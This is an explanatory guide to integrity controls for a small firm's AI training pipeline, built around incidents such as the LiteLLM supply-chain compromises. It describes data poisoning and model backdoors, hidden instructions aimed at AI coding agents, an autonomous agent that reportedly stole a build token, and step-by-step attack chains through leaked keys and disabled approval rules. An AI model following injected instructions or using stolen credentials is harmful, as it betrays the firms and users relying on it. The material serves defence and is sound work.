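# Security of AI training pipelines and cloud infrastructure: integrity controls a small firm can realistically apply

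## What is an AI training pipeline, and what does it mean to keep one intact?

An AI training pipeline is the series of steps and machines that turns raw data and a starting model into a deployed model, one that people or other programs can use. The largest developers run pipelines across many teams and enormous numbers of processors. A small firm usually takes a model that another organisation has trained, trains it a little further on its own data, and connects the result to a website or an app. At either scale, the pipeline takes in and produces files called artefacts, which include datasets, model files, software packages and container images (programs bundled with everything they need to run).

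Keeping a pipeline intact means making sure that every artefact in it is exactly what the firm approved. An engineer can check ordinary software by reading its code, but cannot do this with a trained model, which consists mainly of weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), a guide from an industry project, notes that what a model has learned is spread across all of these numbers. Someone can alter a few of them, and a person reading the file would not recognise the change.

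### The example firm

A hypothetical firm of twelve people, none of them a security specialist, sells booking software to small hotels. It wants a chatbot that answers customers the way its support staff do, and it has 20,000 past support records to train one with. It starts with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, and fine-tunes it, which means continuing its training on the firm's records.

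The firm keeps the records and the model files in a bucket, a storage area it rents from a cloud provider. It trains the model on rented machines with GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation. Its engineers install free Python packages from a public index instead of writing training software from scratch. When the model is ready, the firm serves it through an API, an interface that lets its booking software send the model a question and receive an answer.

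All of this depends on credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that let a person or a program act on a system. The engineers, the scripts and the rented machines all have them.

### One record and one model, from collection to deployment

Record 14,207 is a support exchange in which a hotel owner asked how to refund a guest, and an agent replied that the refund goes back to the card used to pay. It is created in the firm's helpdesk system, and a script copies it into the bucket. At this point, the people who can write to it include the agents, the company that runs the helpdesk system, whoever maintains the copying script, and the customer, who wrote half of it. Anyone who can open a support ticket can therefore put text into the future training set without breaking into anything. Adding or altering training examples to change how the trained model behaves is called data poisoning.

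An engineer downloads the starting model from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face. Until then, the uploader, or anyone who has stolen the uploader's credentials, can change it.

Next, a cleaning script removes duplicates, strips out customers' names and converts the records to the format that the training program expects. It runs on a worker, a machine or container that carries out one pipeline task. Anyone who can edit the script can rewrite all 20,000 records, and so can any of its dependencies, the outside software it needs to run. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the example of a compromised Python package that silently modifies training data. *Development-time threats*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance, explains why the exposure is greater than in ordinary software development. Programmers normally test their work on invented data and keep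 the real data elsewhere, but a model has to train on real data, so the outside packages run right beside it.

During training, a program on the rented GPU machine reads the cleaned records, adjusts the weights and saves intermediate copies of the model, known as checkpoints. The program, its dependencies and anyone who can log in to the machine can change the model. So can anyone who can edit the settings file. Large developers use such a file to set how much of each kind of data the model is trained on; the Coalition for Secure AI gives the example of 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. An attacker who shifts those proportions changes the model without altering any records. After this step, record 14,207 has influenced the weights, but an engineer can't look it up in the model file.

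The firm then evaluates the new model by scoring its answers to a few hundred held-back questions. An attacker who can edit the questions, the scoring script or the pass mark can get a bad model approved, although these edits don't change the model itself.

The approved model then goes back into the bucket. The writers here are all the people and programs with credentials to write to that bucket. In a firm of twelve, that may well mean every engineer, the training job and the build system (the automated service that tests, builds and publishes the firm's code and models). Besides the large model file, the firm has to protect the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces the model can process), vocabulary file, configuration files and code that come with it. OWASP warns that a change to any of these may alter what the model does.

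At deployment, a serving machine loads these files along with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before every customer's question. The build system can make changes at this stage, and so can anyone able to edit the prompt or point the server at a different file. The prompt deserves as much care as the weights. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, the company said someone had changed the bot's prompt and bypassed the usual code review. If xAI's account of its own failure is right, a few lines of text were enough to change Grok's behavior, and a check on the model file would not have detected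 the change.

Throughout the pipeline, far more people and programs can write to the records and the model than need to. The standard remedy is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the permissions its task needs. The cleaning worker needs to read raw records and write cleaned ones, the training job needs to read cleaned records and write a new model, and the serving machine only needs to read the model. OWASP recommends separating storage along these lines so that someone who breaks into a less protected part of the firm cannot reach the training data from there. This takes time to set up and adds some friction to daily work. It fails when an engineer keeps an account with full permissions for convenience and someone steals that engineer's credential.

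### What integrity means, and how a hash tests it

Security specialists divide their subject into confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Identifying and Protecting Assets Against Ransomware and Other Destructive Events* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020) defines confidentiality as preserving the authorised limits on who may see information, and integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". Availability means systems and data are there when people need them. If a thief copies record 14,207, the firm has lost confidentiality, though every file is still intact. If a criminal locks the whole bucket and demands a ransom, the firm has lost availability. If someone edits the record so that refunds go to a bank account named in the chat, the firm has lost integrity, possibly without noticing.

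Protecting one of these does not protect the others. Encrypting the bucket keeps its contents from someone who steals the disks, but it does not stop an intruder with a valid write credential from changing them. Integrity also does not mean that the data are correct. If the support agent gave the hotel owner a wrong answer and the firm approved the dataset anyway, the dataset has full integrity and the chatbot will repeat the mistake.

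Tampering takes two forms, which call for different defences. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance from several countries' cyber-security agencies, describes both. In the first, an attacker hides a program in a saved model or its accompanying files, and the program runs when somebody loads them. The harm to the machine is immediate, because the program can use any credentials it finds there, though the model may still answer normally. In the second, the attacker changes how the model behaves. The change may make the model worse in general, bias it on one subject, or plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. No hostile program runs, so a virus scanner has nothing to detect, and the harm comes later, when customers use the chatbot. The first form can also lead to the second, since a hostile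 program on a training machine is well placed to edit the training data.

A simple check covers a good deal of both. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 64 characters whatever the size of the file. Here are the first sixteen for two versions of a typist's practice sentence, the second of which has a full stop:

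| Text | SHA-256 hash begins |
|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | d7a8fbb307d78094 |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog. | ef537f25c895bfa7 |

The same thing happens with a file of 20,000 records. If the firm notes the file's hash on Monday and somebody changes one word of record 14,207 on Thursday, a hash calculated on Friday will be different, so the firm can detect the change without knowing which record to check. The software is free and the calculation is quick. For a model or dataset made up of many files, the firm keeps a manifest, which lists the files in one approved version and their hashes. OWASP advises hashing a model's weights straight after training, then hashing them again before deployment and comparing the results.

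A hash mismatch shows that something changed, but not who changed it or why. An intruder who can rewrite the files can also rewrite the hash manifest if both are in the same bucket. NCSC New Zealand also points out that a hash confirms only that a file matches its source, so a dataset poisoned before publication will pass. Digital signatures, which tie a file to whoever endorsed it, and provenance records, which tie it to the steps that produced it, partly address this problem.

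### What the cloud provider covers

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* divides security work between Amazon's cloud business and its customers. Amazon protects the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software layer that splits one physical computer among several customers. On a rented machine, the customer looks after everything above that layer: the operating system and its security updates, any software the customer installs, and the firewall settings. The example firm is therefore responsible for keeping its rented GPU machines up to date.

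With a storage bucket, Amazon also runs the operating system and the storage platform. The customer still manages the data, chooses among the encryption options and sets the permissions. If an engineer leaves the bucket open for anyone to write to, that is the customer's responsibility, not Amazon's. Other providers may divide responsibilities differently, so a firm that rents GPUs from a smaller specialist should check that company's terms.

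The firm can hand over more of the work by buying a more finished product. Microsoft advises customers to start with ready-made AI services, to move to configurable ones only if those fall short, and to build custom models only if they have deep expertise in data science and security. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells the ready-made services, but the advice is sensible because a firm does not have to patch a machine that it does not run. The firm still has to decide for itself who on its staff may change the records.

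### Who attacks a firm like this

The best broad evidence on small firms comes from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which draws on cases from October 2024 to November 2025. It counts 7,152 confirmed breaches at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. After rounding, 100% of the attackers were outsiders and 100% wanted money. They first got in by exploiting a software vulnerability in 26% of the breaches, with a stolen credential in 13% and by phishing in 9%. Most of these organisations are ordinary businesses with no training pipeline. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only when data demonstrably reached someone unauthorised, so a quiet edit to a training set would not appear. The figures are therefore a good guide to how intruders get in, but they provide almost no evidence about what intruders might do to a model once inside.

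The example firm should worry first about credential thieves, because its cloud keys give access to both customer records and expensive GPUs that thieves can use at the firm's expense. Opportunists are a close second, and being small and obscure does not protect the firm from them because they do not care which firm they hit. Verizon observes that in the many opportunistic ransomware attacks on small organisations, the victims' industry and revenue mattered less than whether they had compromised credentials (38%) or unpatched devices at the edge of their networks (29%).

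Attackers can also get in through suppliers. Third parties played some part in 55% of the small-business breaches. The example firm's suppliers include the helpdesk company, the volunteers who maintain its Python packages and whoever uploaded its starting model. Any of them could be honest and still pass on an attack if someone else takes over their account.

Insiders rarely appear in Verizon's small-business figures, but they already have access that outside attackers must steal. In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who "maliciously interfered" with model training. Chinese social media posts summarised by Fortune (2024) described a trainee injecting code and altering parameters on a group of GPU machines. ByteDance disputed parts of the story, and the South China Morning Post reported its statement that its commercial projects and large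 language models were unaffected. Even by the company's account, an intern had enough access to disrupt training at one of the world's best-funded AI developers.

Hostile states pose a different problem. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation study of how AI developers can protect their research secrets, sorts attackers into five classes by how much they can spend on a single operation.

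| Class | People and time | Budget, up to | Who this includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates; also insiders, who have less money but more access |
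| 4 | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Defending against the last two classes requires an organisation to change how it operates. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list measures such as isolated facilities shielded against stray electronic signals, staff vetting to government standards and limits on where researchers may travel, and they think some of this may be impossible without a government's help. A firm of twelve people cannot do this. But the experts they consulted also judged several methods usable by all five classes, including amateurs with a budget of $1,000: exposed credentials, misconfigured systems, tricking staff and compromised software packages. These methods depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.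 The study was about theft from leading AI laboratories, so its findings apply only partly to tampering at a small firm, though the methods overlap considerably with Verizon's list of entry routes. The protections it matches to the first two classes are ordinary good practice, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect them to burden daily work very little.

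## How does one stolen credential open the whole pipeline, and how can that be prevented?

A credential often opens a system that stores other credentials, so an intruder can use one to collect more. In October 2026 an intruder did this at LiteLLM and then published malicious software under the company's name. LiteLLM makes a free program, also called LiteLLM, that lets a firm's software call many companies' AI models through one interface. The example firm might well install it. The firm also works much like LiteLLM, since both companies keep their code on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and use a build system to publish what their engineers write.

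### From a published key to a malicious release

On 27 May 2026 someone at LiteLLM uploaded a configuration file to a public GitHub repository, a folder of code that anyone can read. The file contained the master key to an internal tool, the Agent Platform. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the whole attack to this file. Staff quickly noticed the upload, overwrote it and marked the exposed keys to be revoked, so that systems would stop accepting them, but nobody revoked the master key.

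It still worked 136 days later. The Agent Platform was an experiment with AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own. These agents wrote code and submitted it to GitHub as pull requests, which are proposed changes that await approval. This required a GitHub token, and the platform's token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, who can change anything there. On 10 October the intruder used the master key to enter the platform and took the token.

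That gave the intruder control of every repository the company had. The intruder next targeted the build system, which on GitHub runs scripts called workflows whenever somebody changes the code. The intruder added workflows to side branches (working copies of the code) in two repositories, and these workflows sent out the build system's credentials. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) puts this at about 22:11 UTC the same day and adds that the records of both runs disappeared minutes later. The intruder now had the tokens of two engineers with extensive rights over the code. According to Jensen and Wang, the intruder also had tokens for other internal systems and searched those systems mainly for keys to AI companies' models.

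Eleven days later the intruder tried to change the repository that controls LiteLLM's releases so that it would fetch the program from a lookalike whose name differed by one hyphen. The release repository's strict approval rules blocked the change. The intruder then used the owner's token to switch the rules off, started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

Version 1.107.0, which contained a program that steals credentials, was on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC on 21 October. Container images went up at 11:46, and those on the Docker Hub registry stayed up until 14:20.

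The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The number of victims is probably much smaller, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. But within about four and a half hours of the upload, somebody was testing which AI models they could reach with stolen AWS credentials.

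### Revoking an exposed key

If LiteLLM had revoked the master key in May, this attack would have failed at the start, though a determined intruder might have found another way in. Revoking a key takes minutes, and the case for it is stronger than for any other control that could have interrupted the attack.

Deleting the file does not have the same effect, because someone may have copied it while it was public, and GitHub can keep showing an overwritten version to people who know its identifier. Jensen and Wang link to the overwritten file in their report.

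Engineers tend to put off revoking a key because they have copied it into several programs and do not know which ones will stop working. A safe order is to create a replacement, move the programs to it, disable the old key and then try the old key to confirm that the system refuses it. That test would have caught LiteLLM's mistake, since the company had already put the key on its list. Somebody should then check the logs for anything a stranger did with the key while it was exposed. In a small firm, it helps to assign each exposed key to one named person, who closes the task only after seeing the refusal.

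Rotation, or replacing credentials on a schedule, is a backstop for keys that a firm forgets or doesn't know it has lost. If LiteLLM had replaced this key every 90 days, the leaked copy would have stopped working by 25 August at the latest, more than six weeks before the intruder used it. Rotation can't stop a thief who uses a key within hours of stealing it. It also needs attention every quarter and occasionally breaks something, so a small firm should reserve it for the few keys it can't replace with something better.

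Secret scanners automatically search code for leaked credentials by looking for text that matches the format of a known type of key, such as the fixed prefix that many providers use. Some also block uploads that contain a match. GitHub scans public repositories for free, and free tools such as Gitleaks can check private ones. Scanners detect large providers' keys more reliably than passwords a firm invented for its own tools. In LiteLLM's case, blocking the upload would have prevented the leak, but an alert alone would have added little because staff had already seen the problem.

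Keys can also leak into logs, which code scanners don't check. In a separate incident report from March 2026, LiteLLM described a bug that could copy the headers of customers' requests, including API keys in plain text, into usage logs and monitoring records. Anyone with access to those records could read the keys. The remedy is to revoke the key, as with a key in a public file, which is a good reason to practise revocation before an emergency.

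### Giving programs less power

The master key did so much damage because of the token behind it. Jensen and Wang write that the token did not belong to a service account (an account for a program instead of a person) and that nobody had narrowed its scope, the set of systems and actions a credential covers. The agents needed to propose changes to some repositories, but their token could delete all of them.

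If the stolen credential had belonged to a service account that could only open pull requests in two repositories, the intruder could not have switched off the approval rules. It is less clear whether this limit would have stopped the attack earlier, because opening a pull request normally requires creating a branch, and in many repositories a new branch is enough to start a build. GitHub has a separate permission for editing workflow files, which a careful administrator would have withheld. Even then, the intruder could have changed an ordinary script that an existing workflow runs, and that script might have been able to read the build system's credentials.

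The example firm should therefore limit what the agent's account can do and set the build system to release its more powerful credentials only to jobs that run on the main branch, where every change has been reviewed. Both settings take an hour or two. GitHub leaves some of these protections out of its cheaper plans for private repositories, so the firm has to check that a rule is in force before relying on it. The easiest way is to try to break the rule and see whether GitHub blocks the attempt.

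A separate owner account solves the override problem. Whoever manages GitHub writes code from an ordinary account and signs in to the owner account only to change members, billing or rules. Nobody sets up command-line tools with the owner account, so no token for it ends up on a laptop or in an experimental agent platform. This costs almost nothing, though signing in twice is irritating.

It would have made the October attack much harder, since the intruder had already failed to change the release repository by normal means. The attack might still have been possible. With two engineers' tokens, the intruder could perhaps have proposed malicious code in the main repository from one account and approved it from the other. The rest of the team, and the many outsiders who read the project, could have seen that code before anyone released it.

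### Why two-factor login did not stop the intruder

Two-factor login requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. After this check, the site issues a token so that the user does not have to log in again for every action. From then on the site checks only the token, so anyone who has a copy can act as that user.

GitHub asks people to prove their identity again before especially sensitive changes, which protects against somebody who finds an unlocked laptop. According to Jensen and Wang, this check doesn't apply to tokens from GitHub's command-line tool, and the stolen token was of that type. The intruder could therefore switch off the company's rules without logging in again.

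Passkeys make the login much stronger. When an engineer registers one, the device creates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private key and gives the site the public one. To log in, the engineer unlocks the device with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs a random challenge from the site. The site never receives anything a thief could reuse. The browser also ties each passkey to one web address, so a fake GitHub login page, which could collect both a password and a phone code, gets nothing from a passkey.

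Most phones and laptops support passkeys at no extra cost, and a separate hardware key for an owner account costs about as much as a good keyboard. The usual problem is a lost device, so each person should register two. If the firm instead restores access after a phone call, it has replaced a strong login with a weak one. Passkeys would not have stopped the LiteLLM intruder, who never logged in to a GitHub account, but they are still worth having because phishing and stolen credentials were both among the main entry routes in Verizon's small-business figures.

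### Credentials that expire by themselves

The master key and the stolen tokens were long-lived credentials, which work until somebody revokes them. A short-lived credential expires on its own after minutes or hours. A program then needs a way to get a new one, and if it uses a stored password for that, an attacker can steal the password instead.

Cloud providers solve this by letting the build system prove where it is running. Suppose the example firm's build system has to copy an approved model into the storage bucket:

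1. The job asks GitHub for an identity statement. GitHub issues one that names the repository, branch and workflow, and adds its digital signature.
2. The job presents the statement to the cloud provider.
3. The provider checks the signature against GitHub's public key, then compares the details with a rule that the firm wrote earlier. The rule might accept only the release workflow on the main branch of one repository.
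4. If everything matches, the provider returns a token that can write to the models folder and do nothing else. On AWS such a token lasts an hour unless the firm chooses another period.

The build system stores no key to the bucket between jobs, so an intruder who copies its stored credentials cannot use them to open the bucket. Someone who steals the token during a job has to use it almost immediately. The large providers do not charge for the token exchange, and an engineer can usually set it up in an afternoon. The most common mistake is making the rule for who can get a token too broad. If the rule accepts any branch, anyone who can create a branch can get a token. If it does not name the firm's own repositories, strangers may be able to get one too.

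LiteLLM's experience is a useful test of this control because the company had already adopted it. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) reports that an earlier compromise, in March 2026, put two malicious versions on PyPI for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process, according to Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*. It moved testing and release into separate repositories and stopped using long-lived credentials to publish on PyPI.

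This did not help in October, because the genuine release pipeline did the publishing and the intruder never needed a PyPI key. The pipeline had the right identity, so it could obtain a valid token for a malicious package as easily as for a good one. Short-lived credentials stop a thief from using a stolen key elsewhere, but not someone who can issue commands to the system that receives them. The repository and its approval rules therefore need protection.

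LiteLLM had also converted only part of its pipeline. *April Townhall Updates*, by Dholakia and Jaffer, listed the company's goals for the new system, including keeping fewer secrets in the build environment and preventing one compromised step from inheriting access to everything. Six months later the build system still held two engineers' personal tokens, which supplied both identities the intruder needed. A firm that moves to short-lived credentials therefore also has to delete the old ones. An engineer can list every secret stored in the build system and ask what each is for. In a firm of twelve this takes a morning, and it usually turns up a few keys that nobody can explain.

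Since the attack, LiteLLM has also removed a stored signing key. Its pipeline had signed the malicious release like any other. The company replaced the signing key for its container images on 23 October, and it reports that releases from 15 November onward use a signing method that needs no stored key.

### Approval by a second person

Under LiteLLM's normal procedure, an engineer started each release and a special account approved it. That account worked only from a physical device in the company's office. Earlier in the week of the attack, the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often. Any two engineers could then start and approve a release between them, and so could an attacker with two engineers' stolen tokens.

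Requiring the device would have made the attack harder, since an intruder on the internet cannot press a button in an office. But Jensen and Wang concede that it might not have been enough, because the intruder could have used the owner's token to relax or remove that rule too, as with the protections on the release repository. They think the intruder used the engineers' tokens to attract less attention in the logs. With the rule in place, the intruder would have had to make another conspicuous change, which somebody might have noticed.

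An attacker who steals an account that can change an approval rule can bypass that rule. A firm can prevent this by putting the final decision in a system that the first system's owner does not control. The example firm could build and test a new model in GitHub but keep the permission to release it to customers with the cloud provider. AWS access rules can refuse an action unless the person has used a second factor within the last few minutes, so a token copied from a laptop last week would not be enough. An intruder with full control of GitHub could then prepare a bad model but would need a second, unrelated credential to deploy it.

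Temporary exceptions to a rule need an end date. LiteLLM had an ordinary business reason for relaxing its rule, and small firms often will too. An engineer who loosens a rule on Monday can at least set a calendar reminder for Friday and tell everyone that the rule is off. If slow approval is the reason for the exception, it is better to speed up approval, for instance by keeping a second device at another person's desk.

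### What this can mean with two engineers

The example firm has two engineers who can work on the pipeline. If every change needs both, work stops whenever one is on holiday, and within a month each will be approving the other's changes without reading them. The second person's time should go to the few changes that could compromise everything else:

- a new version of the training data or the deployed model
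- any edit to the workflows that build or release software
- any change to who has access to what

For these changes, the reviewer checks only a short list of differences, not the whole project. Everything else can go through with automated tests and one engineer's judgement. The firm accepts the risk that an engineer will merge a bad change to the website, which it can reverse.

The two engineers can also divide ownership, with one holding the owner account on GitHub and the other holding the administrator account at the cloud provider. An attacker who steals every credential from one of them then cannot both alter the pipeline and deploy the result. The firm buys a spare hardware key for each engineer, and the founder keeps both in a safe so an accident does not lock the firm out of its systems. The arrangement causes some friction because each engineer sometimes has to wait for the other.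 It stops working if one of them gets tired of waiting and is given permanent access to the other's account.

The second approver does not always have to be an engineer. The malicious LiteLLM release went out at about 4:40 in the morning in California, where the company works. A founder who can't read code can still phone an engineer and ask whether anyone meant to publish something at that hour. The call has to be by phone because an intruder who controls an engineer's account can answer a chat message from it. This check catches a stolen identity, but not a bad change that the engineer intended.

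When only one engineer is available, a delay can partly replace a second approval. The engineer requests the release, the system notifies everyone, and the release goes ahead an hour later unless somebody objects. The engineer can skip the delay for an urgent repair, as long as skipping it also notifies everyone. A delay is easy to add, but it works only if somebody reads the notification, and perhaps nobody would at 4:40 in the morning.

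Automated review can add another check, but it does not replace a second human reviewer. By May, LiteLLM had made an AI-based security scan compulsory for every pull request. According to LiteLLM's *May Townhall Updates*, the scanner reported 78 of the 89 vulnerabilities that the company fixed in four weeks. This suggests that such tools are good at finding accidental flaws, but it is weak evidence that they would catch deliberate sabotage. An owner who can switch off the approval rules can also skip a compulsory scan.

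Limiting access can slow the response to an emergency. LiteLLM took nearly an hour longer to clear its Docker images than its PyPI package, because colleagues had to wake the few people with access to the Docker registry. A firm that lets only one person publish should let at least two people withdraw releases.

### Permissions for the example firm

The table below applies least privilege to the example firm's people and programs. A firm need not copy every cell. Filling in a table like this is useful mainly because it makes somebody ask why a program has a permission at all.

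| Who or what | Needs to | Should be unable to | How it proves its identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support staff | Answer customers in the helpdesk system | Open the storage bucket, the code or the cloud account | Passkey |
| Engineers' everyday accounts | Propose and review code; start test runs; read cleaned records | Approve their own changes to data, models or workflows; change access rules | Passkey, then a cloud session that ends with the working day |
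| Owner accounts, one for GitHub and one for the cloud | Change members, rules and billing | Issue tokens to programs | Hardware key, with a spare in the safe |
| Build system | Run tests; copy finished builds from the main branch to a waiting area | Read support records; change approval rules; deploy a model alone | Identity exchange; a new token for each job |
| Training job | Read one approved dataset and one starting model; write to a new folder | Overwrite approved files; reach the code or the helpdesk system | Temporary identity that the cloud attaches to the machine |
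| Deployed model | Read its own files and prompt; look up the current customer's bookings | Change its files or prompt; read training records or other customers' bookings | Temporary identity for the serving machine |
| AI coding agent | Create branches and pull requests in named repositories | Merge; edit workflows; see build secrets or customer data | Its own service account, with a token that lasts an hour |

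A training run may last for days, while an access token may last only an hour. Large cloud providers handle this by giving the machine its own identity and supplying fresh tokens for as long as it runs. Smaller companies that rent out GPUs may not offer this. An engineer in a hurry will then copy a personal key onto the rented machine, where any outside package in the training software can read it. A safer option is for the engineer to create a key for that one run, limit it to one input folder and one output folder, and revoke it when the run finishes. Malicious code that steals this key can read the training data and corrupt the new model, but it cannot access the approved one.

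The deployed model also needs tight limits because customers talk to it directly, and some will try to manipulate it. The system prompt can tell it not to reveal other hotels' bookings, but a clever message may get round that instruction. The firm should have its booking software enforce the limit by looking up records with the access rights of the logged-in customer.

AI coding agents work at a program's speed with an engineer's broad access, and firms tend to set them up quickly, as an experiment. An agent also reads text from outside the firm, such as bug reports and package documentation, where a stranger can hide instructions that the agent may follow. A cautious administrator therefore gives the agent only the permissions the firm would give to whoever wrote that text. For example, the administrator lets the agent open a pull request, which a person will review, but not merge one.

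Some firms go further and never give the agent a token. A separate program, called a broker, holds the token and carries out only those agent requests that are on an approved list, so a manipulated agent has no credential to give away. However, attackers can target the broker instead. LiteLLM's Agent Platform stored credentials this way, and a single master key gave access to an owner's token. For a firm of twelve, a narrow token that expires in an hour is simpler to run than a broker and leaves less access behind if somebody forgets about the experiment.

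## How can an outside software package compromise a training run?

A package runs with the permissions of the program that loads it, so a malicious one in the example firm's training job could alter the records or the model, or steal the machine's cloud token. Least privilege limits what such a package can access, but it does not prevent the firm from installing one.

### One installation brings in many packages

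Suppose an engineer installs MLflow, a free program for recording the results of training runs. The installer automatically fetches the other packages MLflow needs, and any packages those need in turn. Packages installed this way are called transitive dependencies. *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an analysis by the threat-intelligence company SOCRadar, lists MLflow among several AI tools that can bring in LiteLLM this way. The firm could therefore have been running LiteLLM in March 2026 without anyone there having heard of it.

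The version that gets installed depends on how each package's author wrote the requirement. If nothing narrows the choice, the installer normally takes the newest version that fits. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026), from an AI company whose engineer ran into the attack, examined the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM. It counted how many would have accepted the malicious versions of March 2026, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

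| Example of the requirement | Meaning | Share of packages | Accepted a malicious version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| litellm | Any version | 12% | Yes |
| litellm>=1.80 | 1.80 or anything newer | 59% | Yes |
| litellm>=1.0,<2.0 | Newer versions, up to a distant limit | 16% | Yes |
| litellm>=1.0,<1.82 | Newer versions, up to a limit below 1.82 | 3% | No |
| litellm==1.80.0 | Exactly this version | 9% | No |

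Of these packages, 88% would have accepted a new version of a dependency. Their developers had a reason to allow this, since an installer cannot combine two packages that require different exact versions of a third. The firm therefore has to specify exact versions in its own project.

### When the code runs

A package can run code before any program uses it, though engineers often assume otherwise. If a package arrives as source code, the installer has to run the author's build script to assemble it. Most other package code runs on import, when a program loads the package. According to FutureSearch, the malicious code in LiteLLM version 1.82.7 ran only when a program imported LiteLLM's proxy server, so developers who used only the ordinary functions were not affected.

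Version 1.82.8 appeared 13 minutes later and did not need to be imported, because it used a startup hook. Each time Python starts, it checks its packages folder for .pth files. These files mostly tell Python where to find more code, but they can also contain an instruction, which Python runs. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* explains that the only way to avoid this is to start Python with a special option, which hardly anybody does. The hook therefore ran in every later Python program on the machine. On the example firm's machines, that would include the cleaning and training scripts, even if neither used LiteLLM.

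Python reads a new .pth file the next time it starts. FutureSearch writes that the hook ran during installation, which is slightly inaccurate, but on a build machine the next start is usually seconds later. An engineer who finds version 1.82.8 on a machine should assume that its code ran.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

Attackers have used packages to reach AI developers. In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a package to PyPI with the same name as one that PyTorch, a widely used training library, kept on its own index. People who installed PyTorch's nightly test version got the attacker's copy. In December 2024, attackers published malicious versions of Ultralytics, a computer-vision package, and PyPI released an analysis the following week.

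The March 2026 attack began with Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security that many firms run in their build systems to search software for known vulnerabilities. According to SOCRadar, an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw stole a powerful token from Trivy's GitHub workflows in late February. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, and the intruder kept some access.

On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used that access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. It also tampered with Trivy's GitHub action, a ready-made step that other projects can call from their workflows. Projects usually refer to an action by a tag, such as a version number, and whoever controls the repository can move a tag to different code. TeamPCP moved 76 of the 77 tags, so workflows that had named the same version for months began running the group's code.

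LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy as a safety check. According to Dholakia and Jaff, this was dangerous because the build installed whatever version of Trivy was current, ran all its steps in one environment, and kept permanent publishing credentials there. Boost Security counted more than 230 secrets that the scanning job could access. TeamPCP obtained the PyPI token and uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. The malicious code collected cloud keys, database passwords, API keys and the SSH keys that engineers use to log in to other machines, then sent them to a web address resembling LiteLLM's.

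Nobody has publicly established how the token leaked. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), an advisory in a public database of software vulnerabilities, attributes the leak to Trivy, as LiteLLM does. But Boost Security checked a sample of LiteLLM's build logs from 19 to 24 March, and all of them showed a clean version of Trivy. It suspects that an engineer or another job downloaded the malicious version directly from GitHub or as a container image. If the leak happened on an engineer's laptop, a better build system would not have prevented it.

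Sources also disagree about how the malicious versions were uploaded. CloudSEK (2026), another threat-intelligence company, wrote that LiteLLM's compromised build published them, while LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes a direct upload that bypassed the build system. CloudSEK later told The Hacker News (2026) that the two accounts cover different stages of one attack. The evidence favours a direct upload, because neither version had a matching release in LiteLLM's GitHub repository.

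FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how a plugin for Cursor, an AI code editor, brought the compromised package onto an engineer's computer. The package's startup hook launched a second Python program, which triggered the hook again, and the copies multiplied until the machine crashed. This mistake by the attackers exposed the malware, which might otherwise have gone unnoticed for much longer.

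TeamPCP also tried to hide the public report. Boost Security found that the group used the GitHub account of LiteLLM's chief executive to close it, while other accounts posted 293 meaningless comments beneath it. A firm should therefore not rely on a project's own page for security news. Independent advisories are more trustworthy but can be slow. OSV's appeared more than five hours after the first upload.

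### Who escaped, and why

LiteLLM reports that the attack did not affect customers running its official Docker image, because the company pins the packages in that image to exact versions. It says users of its hosted service were also unaffected, as were people who installed the program from GitHub or stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier. FutureSearch says the same of anyone who had a lock file (a saved list of exact versions) from before the attack and did not regenerate it that morning.

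These people avoided the compromise without having to detect it, because their systems did not fetch a new version from PyPI while the malicious one was available. LiteLLM had pinned the packages in its product but was exposed because it had not pinned the scanner in its build. Using the Docker image is not enough protection by itself, since attackers published malicious LiteLLM images too in October 2026.

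### How long it lasted and how many it reached

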